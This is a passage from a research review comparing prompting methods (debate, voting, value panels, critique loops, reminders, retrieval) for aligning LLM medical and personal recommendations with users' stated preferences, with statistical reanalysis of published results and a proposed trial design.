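In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents using small models debated for three rounds and beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. That advantage disappeared against a majority vote of nine independent answers. The debates generated about as much text as the votes but used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because each agent reread the growing discussion. Debate still corrected some errors, with teams of different models overturning 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical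 models.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with cheaper alternatives. On difficult multiple-choice questions, its results were:

| Model | One answer | One longer answer | Self-correction | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.3% (253 tokens) | 66.7% (619) | 66.7% (6,170) | 60.7% (17,401) |
| Ministral | 53.7% (786) | 70.0% (1,536) | 65.3% (12,831) | 62.0% (28,631) |
| Llama | 46.0% (290) | 46.7% (1,408) | 47.7% (7,009) | 45.0% (18,723) |

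The longer answer came from a single call in which the model was instructed to work carefully, try several approaches and verify the result. It beat debate for all three models at less than a tenth of the cost. It did worse on hard arithmetic problems, where Qwen scored 43.5% with a longer answer and 58.8% with debate.

Studies of other models found similar results. *PACE* (2026) summarizes several comparisons from 2026. In one, which covered 23 models from eleven developers, debate often tied with or lost to majority voting when both generated the same amount of text. In another, which covered 260 configurations of agents with tools, using several agents helped less as the underlying model improved, and hurt once that model scored above about 45% alone. One exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), in which GPT-4o had to infer product features that a listing didn't state outright. With ten calls for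 each method, debate reached 87.9% and majority voting 86.7%, although the two may not have used the same number of tokens.

Nearly all these questions have a correct answer that is the same for everyone. *Debate or Vote* (2025) includes one dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, on which the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B agents went from 46.1% to 45.6% over five rounds of debate. But the dataset records different people's judgments of general quality, so this result doesn't show whether debate would help a model follow one patient's values.

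Majority voting also has the drawback, for advice based on values, of reinforcing the model's default recommendation. Suppose a model recommends chemotherapy in 88% of its answers to a patient who should receive supportive care. The majority of five independent answers would be chemotherapy about 99% of the time. Voting helps when errors are scattered, but here the model keeps making the same one. A debate among five copies of the model would start from the same lopsided majority, so the critique has to supply a reason to change the recommendation.

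Debates also need a rule for stopping. *HCP-MAD* (2026) ends its two-agent debate when the agents agree or when they keep swapping answers. If they keep swapping, a further stage takes over. In its tests, using more than two agents took considerably more computation and left accuracy about the same.

### Panels that represent different values

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) introduced a panel of smaller models that advise a main model. Each is trained on text from a particular community, so the method requires more than prompting. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested it on health questions. In one part of the test, eight models had to answer in line with a given value or group, usually by choosing between two or three options. For every model, the two best methods were using the unmodified model and adding an ordinary prompt with instructions to follow the value or group. The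 panel did worse, especially on questions about values in specific situations.

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained panel with characters that a model invents for each case. One is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective wellbeing and has a duty to reduce harm to the population. The main model selects the character that best matches the requested value and bases its answer on that character's comment. This method had the highest accuracy for almost all seven models tested, at 66.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 64.8% for ChatGPT. But the comparison left out ordinary prompting, which had been one of the two best methods in the earlier test. Some of the gain may also have come from the stronger models that helped create the characters and their comments.

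A panel can also produce a list of viewpoints instead of a decision. *VISPA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, criticises Zhong and colleagues' system for this. In a case about removing a tumour, their system listed ethical frameworks without ranking them, while the rival method dealt directly with consent, risks and uncertainty.

The larger problem is whose values should decide. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a panel in which no agent can determine the outcome alone, and any remaining disagreement is explained to the user. That makes sense for a hospital policy that affects many people. But if a patient has already said that quality of life comes first, agents that represent longevity, cost and duty shouldn't outvote her. A panel is more useful to her before she states a priority, when it can show her considerations she may have overlooked.

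### When a review makes the advice worse

Review can damage a good draft. Suppose a share $a$ of drafts is right, the loop corrects a share $f$ of the wrong ones, and it spoils a share $d$ of the right ones. Afterwards, the share of right answers is

$$a(1-d)+(1-a)f$$

With $f=0.4$ and $d=0.1$, a model that starts at 40% rises to 60%, but a model that starts at 80% stays at 80%. The review has fewer errors to correct in a better model's drafts and more good drafts it could spoil, which may be one reason additional agents help strong models less.

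DeepSeek-R1's results in *RefineBench* show how much damage revision can do. Between its second and third attempts, 8.1% of its judged results changed from wrong to right and 19.1% from right to wrong. These must be shares of checklist items, since only about 8% of its answers met every criterion. The model therefore corrected about 14% of the items it had failed and spoiled about 43% of those it had satisfied. These losses were not visible in its overall pass rate, which hardly changed.

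A reviewer is more likely to object to a sound recommendation when the prompt demands faults. For example, if chemotherapy is the better option whichever value a patient holds, a reviewer with an "issues" list to fill in may still object that the treatment is burdensome. The reviewer needs an explicit option to keep the draft, and software should store the draft so that a worse revision doesn't replace it. Maram and colleagues' method does this by choosing between the old and new versions, though the quality of the choice depends on the critic.

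A reviewer can also approve a bad draft. In the audit by Chandak and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave patients' wishes little weight when it wrote recommendations, and it may do the same when it reviews them. Or it may approve any draft that mentions the patient's value. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper about training, addresses a similar problem with a scoring guide. The guide gives an answer at most one point out of five for personal details with "limited or forced effect" and subtracts points for unrelated ones. A clinical reviewer could likewise check which option the draft recommends, rather than whether it mentions the value.

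A tester can look for both problems by planting drafts. For the woman who puts quality of life first, the four drafts would be:

| Planted draft | Mentions her value | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | Yes | Revise |
| Chemotherapy | No | Revise |
| Supportive care | Yes | Keep |
| Supportive care | No | Keep |

A reviewer that approves only the drafts that mention her value is checking the wording. A reviewer that approves both chemotherapy drafts may share the drafter's default toward treatment. To check, the tester can give it the same drafts for the woman who wants as much time as possible, for whom the right verdicts are reversed. A reviewer with that default would catch the errors for this second woman but miss them for the first.

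### A loop that uses the critique

The following review prompt includes the clinical case but leaves out the draft's reasoning, so a sentence about quality of life can't influence the verdict:

```
Case: {case, with the expected results of each option}
The patient says: {statement}
Recommended option: {option}

Reply with one JSON object. Write the fields in this order.
"criteria": what this patient would accept and refuse, based only
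  on the statement. Leave empty if no preference is stated.
"comparison": how each medically reasonable option meets the criteria
"best": the option that meets them best, or "no clear difference"
"critique": if "best" differs from the recommended option, what the
  recommended option would cost this patient. Otherwise, "none".
```

Code compares "best" with the recommended option. If they match, or if there is no clear difference, the loop stops and the draft is kept. Otherwise, the code sends the critique to the model that wrote the draft and instructs it to check the critique against the case, then either change the recommendation or explain why the critique is wrong. The loop stops after a second review. If the reviewer still disagrees, the physician sees both options.

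For the woman who puts quality of life first, the draft recommends chemotherapy. The review lists "few heavy side effects" and "a shorter life is acceptable" as her criteria. Chemotherapy fails the first criterion and supportive care fits both, so the review lists supportive care as "best". Its critique says chemotherapy would fill most of her remaining time with the side effects she wants to avoid. The revision recommends supportive care, the second review agrees, and the loop ends after four calls.

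The token counts below are estimates, with the draft close to the pilot's baseline average:

| Call | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 370 | 420 |
| First review | 550 | 200 |
| Revision | 1,050 | 420 |
| Second review | 550 | 200 |
| Total | 2,520 | 1,240 |

The full loop uses 3,760 tokens, nearly five times the 790 used for the draft alone. When the draft passes the first review, the loop ends after two calls and 1,540 tokens. If a third of drafts need revision, the average is about 2.7 calls and 2,280 tokens. Longer texts use more tokens. *PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi) reports about 3,000 additional input tokens and 1,000 additional output tokens per round of review on the long plots.

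A test of this loop should include a single call in which the model writes the same "criteria" and "comparison" fields before making its recommendation. A single call costs less and produces no first draft that the model might justify instead of revising. If it follows patients' values as well as the loop does, the benefit comes from the criteria, and the second pass isn't worth the extra expense.

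## Direct comparisons of the techniques

The second phase of the Medicaid pilot tested all six techniques in the same way, which no other published experiment seems to have done. Basu gave GPT-5.2 one cardiology vignette under all 13 conditions, once with each of the six modified prompts, for 78 trials at temperature 0. The baseline is GPT-5.2's 13 first-phase answers to the same vignette.

| Prompt | Mean VSI | DCR | Latency | Output tokens |
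|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.167 | 0.500 | 8.8 s | 424 |
| Value elicitation | 0.146 | 0.500 | 10.5 s | 482 |
| Decision matrix | 0.229 | 0.625 | 14.4 s | 782 |
| Contrastive explanation | 0.229 | 0.500 | 11.0 s | 512 |
| Few-shot rules | 0.229 | 0.500 | 9.2 s | 415 |
| Second-pass auditor | 0.167 | 0.500 | 9.1 s | 431 |
| Self-report of defaults | 0.229 | 0.625 | 10.8 s | 519 |

GPT-5.2 marked the patient's values as acknowledged in every answer to a stated value, with every prompt, so that measure could not improve. Basu writes that three of the six mitigations shifted at least one measure, but the published table shows that five did, all except the auditor arm, which matches the baseline on both VSI and DCR. None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.31 and 1 even before correcting for six comparisons.

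The decision matrix had the largest overhead, adding 5.6 seconds and 84% more output to each answer. The self-report prompt reached the same VSI and DCR with only 22% more output, so it would be the more efficient choice if the gains were real.

### How few answers lie behind the averages

The differences are easier to judge as counts. A mean VSI is the total distance of the 12 scores from the control score, divided by 12 × 4 = 48, so one point on one answer changes the mean by 1/48, or 0.021. The counts below are calculated from Basu's published averages and don't appear in the paper.

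| Prompt | Total distance from the control | Scores that differ from the baseline run (of 13) | Sum of those differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 points | | |
| Value elicitation | 7 | 2 | −2 |
| Decision matrix | 11 | 5 | −1 |
| Contrastive explanation | 11 | 2 | −3 |
| Few-shot rules | 11 | 5 | −3 |
| Second-pass auditor | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Self-report of defaults | 11 | 5 | −1 |

The drop under elicitation is one point, and each gain is a total of three points across 12 answers. The DCR gain of 0.125 for the matrix and the self-report is one statement out of eight, which can result from a one-point change in one answer.

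Elicitation must also have changed the control score. Two of its 13 scores differ from the baseline, and both are one point lower. If both belonged to patients who had stated a value, each change would have moved one patient's distance from the control by one point, up or down, and the total of 8 would have become 6, 8 or 10. The published VSI corresponds to 7, so one of the two must have been the control score, which fell from 4 to 3. All 12 distances were then measured from a different control score, although 11 of the 12 patients with a stated value got the same score as before. The lower VSI is therefore no evidence that listing the values made GPT-5.2 less sensitive to them.

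If the control score had instead moved in the other direction, to 5, and the other 12 scores had stayed at their baseline values, the VSI could have reached 20/48, or 0.417. That would have looked like a major improvement, even though no patient would have received different advice.

The gains have a similar weakness, because all five prompts that changed the first answer lowered the scores on balance. The control scored 4, near the top of the scale, so a lower score is usually further from it, and VSI tends to rise whatever the patient asked for. Under the few-shot rules, four scores fell by a point, one rose by a point, and the control stayed the same. GPT-5.2 may have become slightly gentler overall instead of more attentive to each patient, which would also explain why VSI rose and DCR did not.

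### Why the significance tests could not succeed

Basu compared each prompt with the baseline using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ignores pairs of scores that don't differ. The smallest p-value the test can give is 0.5 when two pairs differ and 0.0625 when five do. Reaching the corrected threshold of 0.0083 requires at least eight changed scores that all move the same way.

The test also compared the wrong quantity. It checked whether scores under a new prompt tended to be higher or lower than at baseline, but an ideal prompt would lower scores for patients who want gentler care and raise them for patients who want more aggressive care, and those changes would cancel out. Basu could have tested how far each score moved in the direction the patient asked for.

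### The auditor arm as a rerun

Basu never used the auditor's comments to revise a recommendation, so the auditor arm's 13 scores are in effect a rerun of the baseline and give an estimate of chance variation. Two of them changed, one up and one down. Elicitation and the contrastive prompt changed no more than two scores each. The other three prompts changed five each, but if they had no more effect than a rerun, a difference at least as large as five versus two would occur about 38% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, treating the answers as independent).

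Two changes in 13 is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 45%. When Chandak and colleagues reran their clinical dilemmas unchanged, 3% of the models' choices changed. The pilot's interval includes that figure, but a choice between two treatments may well vary less between reruns than a self-rated score.

There is a little evidence in favour of the techniques. Four of the five altered prompts reached a total of 11 points, while both runs of the baseline prompt reached 8, so an unusually low baseline doesn't obviously explain the difference. But the pilot didn't test a placebo (an addition of similar length unrelated to values), so any extra paragraph might have changed the scores as much.

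Basu concludes from this phase that the matrix and the self-report did best because both require reasoning about several aspects of treatment before the recommendation, and that prompts alone are unlikely to close the gap between acknowledging values and acting on them. A difference of one statement out of eight supports neither conclusion, and it isn't clear that GPT-5.2 wrote the matrix or the self-report before its recommendation.

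### Reminders, critiques and examples in long conversations

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison using PrefEval, a new benchmark of 1,000 everyday preferences on topics such as travel, shopping and entertainment. A user might mention not liking jazz, talk about other things for a while, and then ask what to do in New Orleans. The researchers wrote each final question so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference. Between the preference and the question, they inserted turns from real chat logs, up to about 100,000 tokens.

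They compared the models' unaided answers with four kinds of help. One version of the task offered four options, of which only one fitted the preference. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy was:

| Method | What it adds | With 3,000 tokens | With 84,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Nothing | 74% | 53% |
| Reminder | A sentence telling the model to consider the user's stated preference | 96% | 82% |
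| Self-critique | A critique of the first answer, then a revision | 77% | 37% |
| Few-shot reasoning | Examples that reason from a preference to an answer | 90% | 75% |
| Retrieval | The earlier exchanges most similar to the question, found by software | 97% | 81% |

In the long conversation, models did worse with self-critique than with no help. According to Zhao and colleagues, models that couldn't find the preference tended to invent one while revising and then switch to another option at random. When the models wrote their own answers, the reminder also beat self-critique and few-shot reasoning. Retrieval did best for most of the six main models, but the reminder matched or beat it for Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral 8x7B.

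Zhao and colleagues also tested three of the strongest models of the time on one topic, restaurants for travellers, with and without the reminder. These figures are for written answers:

| Model | 10 turns: no help / reminder | 300 turns: no help / reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% / 45% | 2% / 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% / 91% | 9% / 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% / 98% | 14% / 98% |

At 10 turns, one sentence greatly improved the answers of all three models. At 300 turns, it helped only o1-preview, which reasons before it answers and may have used that reasoning to search the conversation. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the answers, and a manual check of 200 judgments found errors in 5%, too few to explain gains of 38 to 84 points.

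PrefEval mostly tests whether a model remembers a preference and recognizes when to use it. With only about 200 tokens in the prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet chose the right option 95% of the time without help. Following the preference also requires little sacrifice. For example, a visitor who dislikes jazz loses almost nothing by skipping a jazz club. The cancer patient who puts quality of life first states her preference right beside her question, but following it would shorten her life by about eight months. Reminding the model of her preference can't help it determine whether that is worth it to her.

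The Medicaid pilot's baseline prompt already contained a reminder of this kind, so Basu's baseline scores include any effect of the reminder.

One type of error in PrefEval does resemble the clinical problem. Some answers acknowledged the right preference and then recommended something that violated it. The models mostly overlooked the preference when they had no help, and this second error emerged once help made them overlook it less often.

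Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on answers the model had written when given the reminder, using 80% of the topics. On the remaining topics, the fine-tuned model followed preferences without a reminder, and did so better than the original model with retrieval. Training with 10 unrelated turns between the preference and the question also improved its answers when the gap was 70 turns. Since the training answers came from the same model, it could evidently use preferences before fine-tuning but rarely did so unprompted.

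### Results on newer models

PrefEval's models are all out of date now, but Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison, without self-critique, on seven newer ones, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in *Towards Natural Personalization*. Their 100 synthetic users revealed preferences over several sessions through remarks about their experiences. With 142,000 tokens of history, a reminder, three worked examples and retrieval all helped GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini by similar amounts, so the reminder, as the simplest, was the best choice. With 247,000 tokens, retrieval helped both models most. For Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, retrieval was already the best method at 142,000 tokens.

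The pattern is the same as in PrefEval, but it appears at greater lengths. A reminder is enough while the model can find the preference by itself, and at lengths where it can't, software has to find it. The results come from a single run with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, so small differences between methods mean little.

Guo and colleagues also asked questions that depended on unstated preferences implied by ones users had expressed. For instance, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may want eco-friendly cleaning products too. With a reminder, the five models other than GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored higher on these questions than they had without one on questions about expressed preferences. Those models could make the inference but usually didn't without a reminder. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved with a reminder, but stayed below their scores for expressed preferences.

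Retrieval works only if the history states the preference in words that resemble the question. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, tested preferences that change after a life event. One simulated user enjoys Socratic discussion but wants direct frameworks after she becomes a chief executive, and she doesn't state the new preference when she mentions the job. For each question, the model chose among five replies, and one of the wrong ones often fitted the old preference. Replacing the full history with retrieved turns lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to about 40–42%. One standard retrieval method found the conversation about the life event in 18.5% of cases, compared with 22.1% expected from a random selection of the same size.

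Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon 200 of these questions with only the relevant conversations, about 5,300 tokens. GPT-6 Astra was right 27% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points, to roughly 49% and 69%. Stating a value therefore helps even the newest models, but they still often choose a reply that doesn't fit it. Some of those errors reflect unclear replies, since the same two models were right only about 82% of the time when they read a single reply and had to name the preference behind it.

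Recall is no longer the main obstacle when the system supplies the preferences directly. All ten models in *BenchPreS* (2026) could repeat every preference in their input, yet they still made mistakes about when to apply them. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied this with eight current models and 1,227 pairs of situations. The preference and the request are the same in both situations, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In the second situation, the credit left on the user's wristband covers only coffee from the self-serve urn.

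Claude Opus 5 handled the coffee case correctly when it chose from four prepared replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. This gap was typical. Most models handled both situations in a pair correctly 54% to 66% of the time when choosing a reply (24% for Grok 4.6), but only 4% to 18% of the time when writing one. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lu and colleagues scored them differently and left out pairs with hedged answers.

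Lu and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true of the user and still not apply. With this prompt, Claude Opus 5 wrongly followed the preference in 3.6% of cases when choosing among replies, down from 11.5%. In written answers, GPT-6 Astra handled both situations correctly in 26.8% of pairs, up from 17.9%, but it still applied the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs. Testing prompts only by having models pick from a list can therefore make a technique look more effective than it would be in a written recommendation.

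### What an adequate trial would need

Basu plans a larger run with 20 to 30 vignettes, repeated trials, higher temperatures and a blinded panel of clinicians, but no results seem to have appeared. Chandak and colleagues also leave open whether models can adopt different clinical priorities on request. To settle which techniques work, a trial would need more cases than Basu plans and several comparison prompts that the pilot lacked.

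| Prompt in the trial | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Starting point |
| Plain prompt, run again | Shows how much changes by chance |
| Short placebo and long placebo | Show the effect of extra text that has nothing to do with values |
| One-sentence reminder | Shows whether a more elaborate technique adds anything |
| The six techniques, with the order of their fields corrected | The comparison itself |

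A placebo, such as a request to summarize the medical facts first, should match the technique in both prompt length and answer length. The trial needs two placebos because the techniques differ in answer length. In the pilot, the matrix added 358 output tokens per answer, while answers under the few-shot rules were slightly shorter than the baseline.

As in the proposed test of value lists, each case would have two patients with opposite values and a third who states none. A panel of clinicians would choose an option for each patient in advance. The main outcome would be the share of cases in which the model's recommendations match the panel's choices for both patients who state values. Scoring the pair together, as Lu and colleagues do, gives a model no credit for recommending the same treatment to both when the panel would advise them differently. The third patient would show whether a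 prompt also changes what the model recommends when no values are stated.

Repeated runs are useful but can't replace additional cases. If $n$ is the number of cases and $r$ the number of runs per case, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nr}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{case}}$ is the variance between cases and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ the variance between runs of the same case. Suppose these are 0.20 and 0.05, which is plausible because models usually repeat their choices. With 100 cases and one run each, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points. Ten runs per case reduce it only to 4.5, whereas 200 cases with one run each reduce it to 3.5. Five runs would be enough to measure the variation, and any money left over should go into more cases.

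The number of cases a trial needs depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. The estimates below assume that the trial tests every prompt on the same cases, compares each of the six techniques with a placebo, and corrects for the six comparisons. They also assume that each technique fails on 5% of the cases the placebo gets right.

| Cases corrected | Cases spoiled | Net improvement | Cases needed for 80% power |
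|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 20 points | 88 |
| 20% | 5% | 15 points | 132 |
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | 240 |

These counts include only cases in which the panel would advise the two patients differently. The study should also include cases in which the panel would give both the same advice, and analyse them separately. Detecting smaller effects takes many more trials. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which compared three ways of prompting models to predict a user's choices, used 1,302 trials to have 95% power to detect a 5-point departure from chance. Detecting a 5-point difference between two prompts (50% against 55%), with separate trials for each, would take about 2,600 trials per prompt.

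Models should answer in ordinary prose wherever the technique allows it. Chandak and colleagues avoided a fixed output format because they thought it might cut reasoning short and change the decision. They had a second model extract the choice from each answer, and its extractions matched a human reader's on all 50 answers they checked. Hedged answers need their own category, because leaving them out would make a prompt that led the model to hedge on hard cases look better than it was.

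Clinicians would then judge a sample of the recommendations for medical quality and for fit with the patient's values, without knowing which prompt or model produced them. The judges should see only the recommended option and a short reason in a common format, because a table of weights or a list of values would reveal the prompt. A model could judge the remaining answers. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) used a judge from a different family than any model it tested, to reduce the risk that the judge would favour answers from its own family. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, by contrast, one DeepSeek model judged the written answers of another. *ProcessPrefBench* also had one judge score the preference and another check the task without seeing the criteria for the preference.

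The trial should include at least four current models from different developers, and its main result should be the average effect across them. The researchers should publish their predictions, main outcome and analysis plan before collecting any answers, which Basu did not do. The analysis should treat all answers to the same case as one cluster, because 60 answers about one patient with chest pain provide little evidence about other patients.

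With 132 cases, three patients, 11 prompts, five runs and four models, the trial would need about 87,000 answers, plus calls for second-pass review. These would cost less than $1,000 at GPT-5.2's prices, though newer models may cost more. The clinicians' time is the larger expense. If physicians rejected as large a share of drafts as they did for Chandak and colleagues, 132 usable cases would require about 290 drafts. Each physician who answered that study's 50 final cases took about an hour for the whole set. At that pace, a panel of nine would need about 48 hours in total to choose an option for both patients in all 132 cases.

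## When prompts cause overreaction or other side effects

A prompt can also make a model *overreact*, which means changing a recommendation more than the user's values and the facts together justify. Sometimes no change is justified. The value may be irrelevant, as when a patient asks for the cheaper of two treatments and both are free to her. Safety or evidence may outweigh the value. For example, a patient who dislikes taking pills still needs the drugs that stop a new stent in her heart from clotting, and if she refuses them, the model should explain the risk instead of recommending that she stop. The usual advice may also already serve the value, as when a patient wants a simple plan and the standard treatment is one tablet a day.

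Overreaction differs from *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with their opinions at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a patient with bacterial meningitis prefers natural remedies. A model that recommends herbal tea instead of antibiotics has overreacted to a sincere preference. It would be sycophantic if it agreed with the patient's false claim that antibiotics don't work against meningitis. A tester can tell the two apart by changing the preference and the factual claim separately. They also need different fixes, because an instruction to correct false claims doesn't help a model decide how much weight to give a preference.

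### A higher VSI with worse advice

In this invented case, a 58-year-old has a colon tumour that has grown into the wall of the bowel but no further. Surgery cures most such patients. The tumour is too deep to remove through a colonoscope, the camera tube doctors use to examine the bowel, and chemotherapy after surgery would add side effects without a known benefit. Surgery is the right recommendation for all the patients below.

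A designer who wants more sensitivity adds the sentence "Make sure your recommendation clearly reflects the patient's values." The numbers are aggressiveness scores from 1 to 5.

| Patient's statement | Plain prompt | With the added sentence | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Operation (4) | Operation (4) | |
| Longest life at any burden | Operation (4) | Operation and chemotherapy (5) | Side effects for no known gain |
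| Quality of life first | Operation (4) | Treat symptoms only (2) | The growing tumour would make her life worse |
| Lower cost where reasonable | Operation (4) | Removal by colonoscope (3) | Leaves cancer behind |
| Non-drug approaches first | Operation (4) | Change of diet (2) | Doesn't treat the cancer, and an operation isn't a drug |

With the plain prompt, no score differs from the control, so VSI and DCR are both 0. With the added sentence, the four scores differ from the control by 1, 2, 1 and 2 points. The average difference is 1.5 out of a possible 4, so the VSI is 0.375, higher than for any model or prompt in the Medicaid pilot. All four scores also moved in the direction the pilot would have predicted, so the DCR is 1. The prompt does very well on both measures, even though the added sentence changed the advice from right to wrong for all four patients.

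### Preferences applied where they don't belong

Studies of chat assistants that store users' preferences show how often models apply a preference to an unrelated request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark with a test set of 953 pairs of a preference and a request. For each pair, the right response is to ignore the preference, consider it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. In one example, a user who likes challenging routes asked for a family outing by car. GPT-4.1 recommended a gravel road, a hike on an unrestored section of the Great Wall and a trek through a stream, which are unsuitable for a trip with children.

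In one task, the models classified how to use the preference. In the other, they wrote an answer, and GPT-4.1 judged how they had used the preference. The table shows how often they were right when they should have ignored the preference. The reminder was that they could disregard preferences that didn't fit.

| Model | Classifying: plain / reminder / step by step | Writing: plain / reminder / step by step |
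|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% / 6% / 33% | 46% / 38% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22% / 38% / 42% | 2% / 4% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% / 28% / 46% | 6% / 2% / 0% |
| GPT-5 | 6% / 12% / 28% | 7% / 8% / 0% |

People classified 86% of these cases correctly. Telling the models to reason step by step improved classification for all four but made their written answers worse, possibly because reasoning about a preference adds more words about it to the text the model is continuing. When Feng and colleagues gave a model an irrelevant preference for lively gatherings and asked about a present for a cat, words like "lively" and "reunion" became more likely in its answer.

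A more elaborate prompt, RP-Reasoner, did much better. One call ranks the three possible uses of the preference by how well each explains the wording of the request. For example, someone who wanted a rough road for a family trip would probably have mentioned it. Another call ranks the uses by how plausible each is for a person with that preference. Code adds the ranks, and a last call writes the answer based on the use with the best combined rank. This raised the accuracy of written answers to between 70% and 78% when the preference was irrelevant. But Qwen's accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the preference should have had some influence. When relevant and irrelevant preferences appeared together, each model handled all of them correctly in at most 4% of its written answers.

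The reminder made results much worse in another test, which used failures collected from a commercial assistant. A plain prompt handled every preference correctly in 48% of these cases, compared with 13% for the reminder and 73% for RP-Reasoner. Because the cases were all known failures, these rates don't apply to ordinary requests, but they qualify the good results for reminders in PrefEval, where the user's preference always mattered to the final question.

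### Deciding whether a preference applies

A model may apply an irrelevant preference because it wrongly judges it relevant, or because it judges correctly but then writes an answer that contradicts that judgment. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, separated these causes by testing four open models on RPEval and BenchPreS. The models labelled each preference "Apply" or "Suppress", wrote an answer, or did both in one reply, with the labels first. In a fourth setup, the researchers obtained the labels in a separate call and put them in the prompt for the answer.

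The results below are for BenchPreS, where the recipient and the task determine which preferences are appropriate. Leakage is how strongly an answer reflects the preferences it should leave out, scored from 1 to 10 by GPT-5.4.

| Model | Irrelevant preferences labelled correctly: labels only / labels, then answer | Leakage: answer only / one reply / separate call |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% / 19% | 9.3 / 8.6 / 2.7 |
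| Ministral-3-14B | 79% / 66% | 9.0 / 6.9 / 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% / 77% | 9.5 / 3.1 / 1.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% / 90% | 9.4 / 1.8 / 1.1 |

All four models labelled irrelevant preferences less accurately when they also had to answer the request. In 11 of 12 comparisons across both benchmarks, models more often gave a wrong label and followed it in the answer than gave a correct label and contradicted it. This suggests that the main problem was deciding which preferences were relevant.

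To find out what changed, Jang and colleagues used signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they answer "yes". They computed a score from the probabilities the model gave the two labels:

$$s=\log p(\text{Apply})-\log p(\text{Suppress})$$

For Ministral-3-8B on BenchPreS, an instruction to answer the request after labelling the preferences raised the score for "Apply" by about 3.0 on average, before the model had started its answer. That is enough to raise a 10% probability of "Apply" to about 70%. An instruction to write a fixed phrase after the labels raised the score by only 0.1. Relevant preferences still scored higher than irrelevant ones about as reliably as before, so the model had become more likely to apply any preference, relevant or not. Sycophancy is an unlikely explanation because users hadn't expressed an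 opinion or put pressure on the model.

More reasoning didn't reduce GPT-OSS-20B's leakage on BenchPreS, which was 8.0 at its lowest reasoning setting and 8.1 at its highest. Subtracting the average shift from Ministral-3-8B's score before it chose each label raised its accuracy on irrelevant preferences from 15% to 71% in cases not used to estimate the shift. But users of chat products can't do this, because they don't control how the model selects its labels.

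The separate call needs only prompts. On BenchPreS, it reduced leakage without making the models neglect preferences that applied. It was less reliable when the models had to infer preferences from past conversations. In that setting, both Ministral models leaked more with a separate call than with a single reply.

The value-list prompt proposed earlier has the model write what each value "supports" and then recommend a treatment in the same reply. These results suggest separating the two steps, because a model that is about to recommend a treatment might be more likely to say that every value favours one. A tester could request the list in its own call and check whether "neither" becomes more common. The effect may be smaller in medicine, because what patients tell a physician is usually more relevant than a stored taste in music.

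### Prompts that make a model cautious about everything

A preference can also be relevant but out of date. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 25,006 conversational turns in five languages. At each turn, the user's preference was settled, uncertain or revised. People in a preliminary study wanted the assistant to act on a settled preference, but to ask, check or hedge when it was uncertain. The models' written answers took an acceptable approach in 83% of turns with a settled preference, 37% with an uncertain one and 48% with a revised one. When the prompt named the right approach, the models carried it out in 95% of turns, so here too most failures came from choosing the wrong approach.

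None of five remedies that did not change the models' weights helped in all three situations. Worked examples improved the choice of approach by 4.7% for revised preferences but worsened it by 3.4% for settled ones. Dey and colleagues say that several of the prompts made models more cautious in general, so they hedged even when there was no reason to. A patient who has clearly said that she wants supportive care would then get a list of options. Training with a reward based partly on the models' internal activations worked better, raising the average share of acceptable approaches in four open models from 48.0% to 65.5%.

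### Reworded cases

A recommendation should stay the same when someone describes the same facts differently. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, collected 24,070 decisions from datasets on moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicting personal duties. They used language models to rewrite the cases in three ways while preserving the facts:

- **Value emphasis** draws attention to a value that favours the option the tested model had rejected. A post with "harmful ideology" becomes a contested idea that raises an open debate.
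- **Time** describes one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant.
- **Vividness** describes one option as a concrete action scene.

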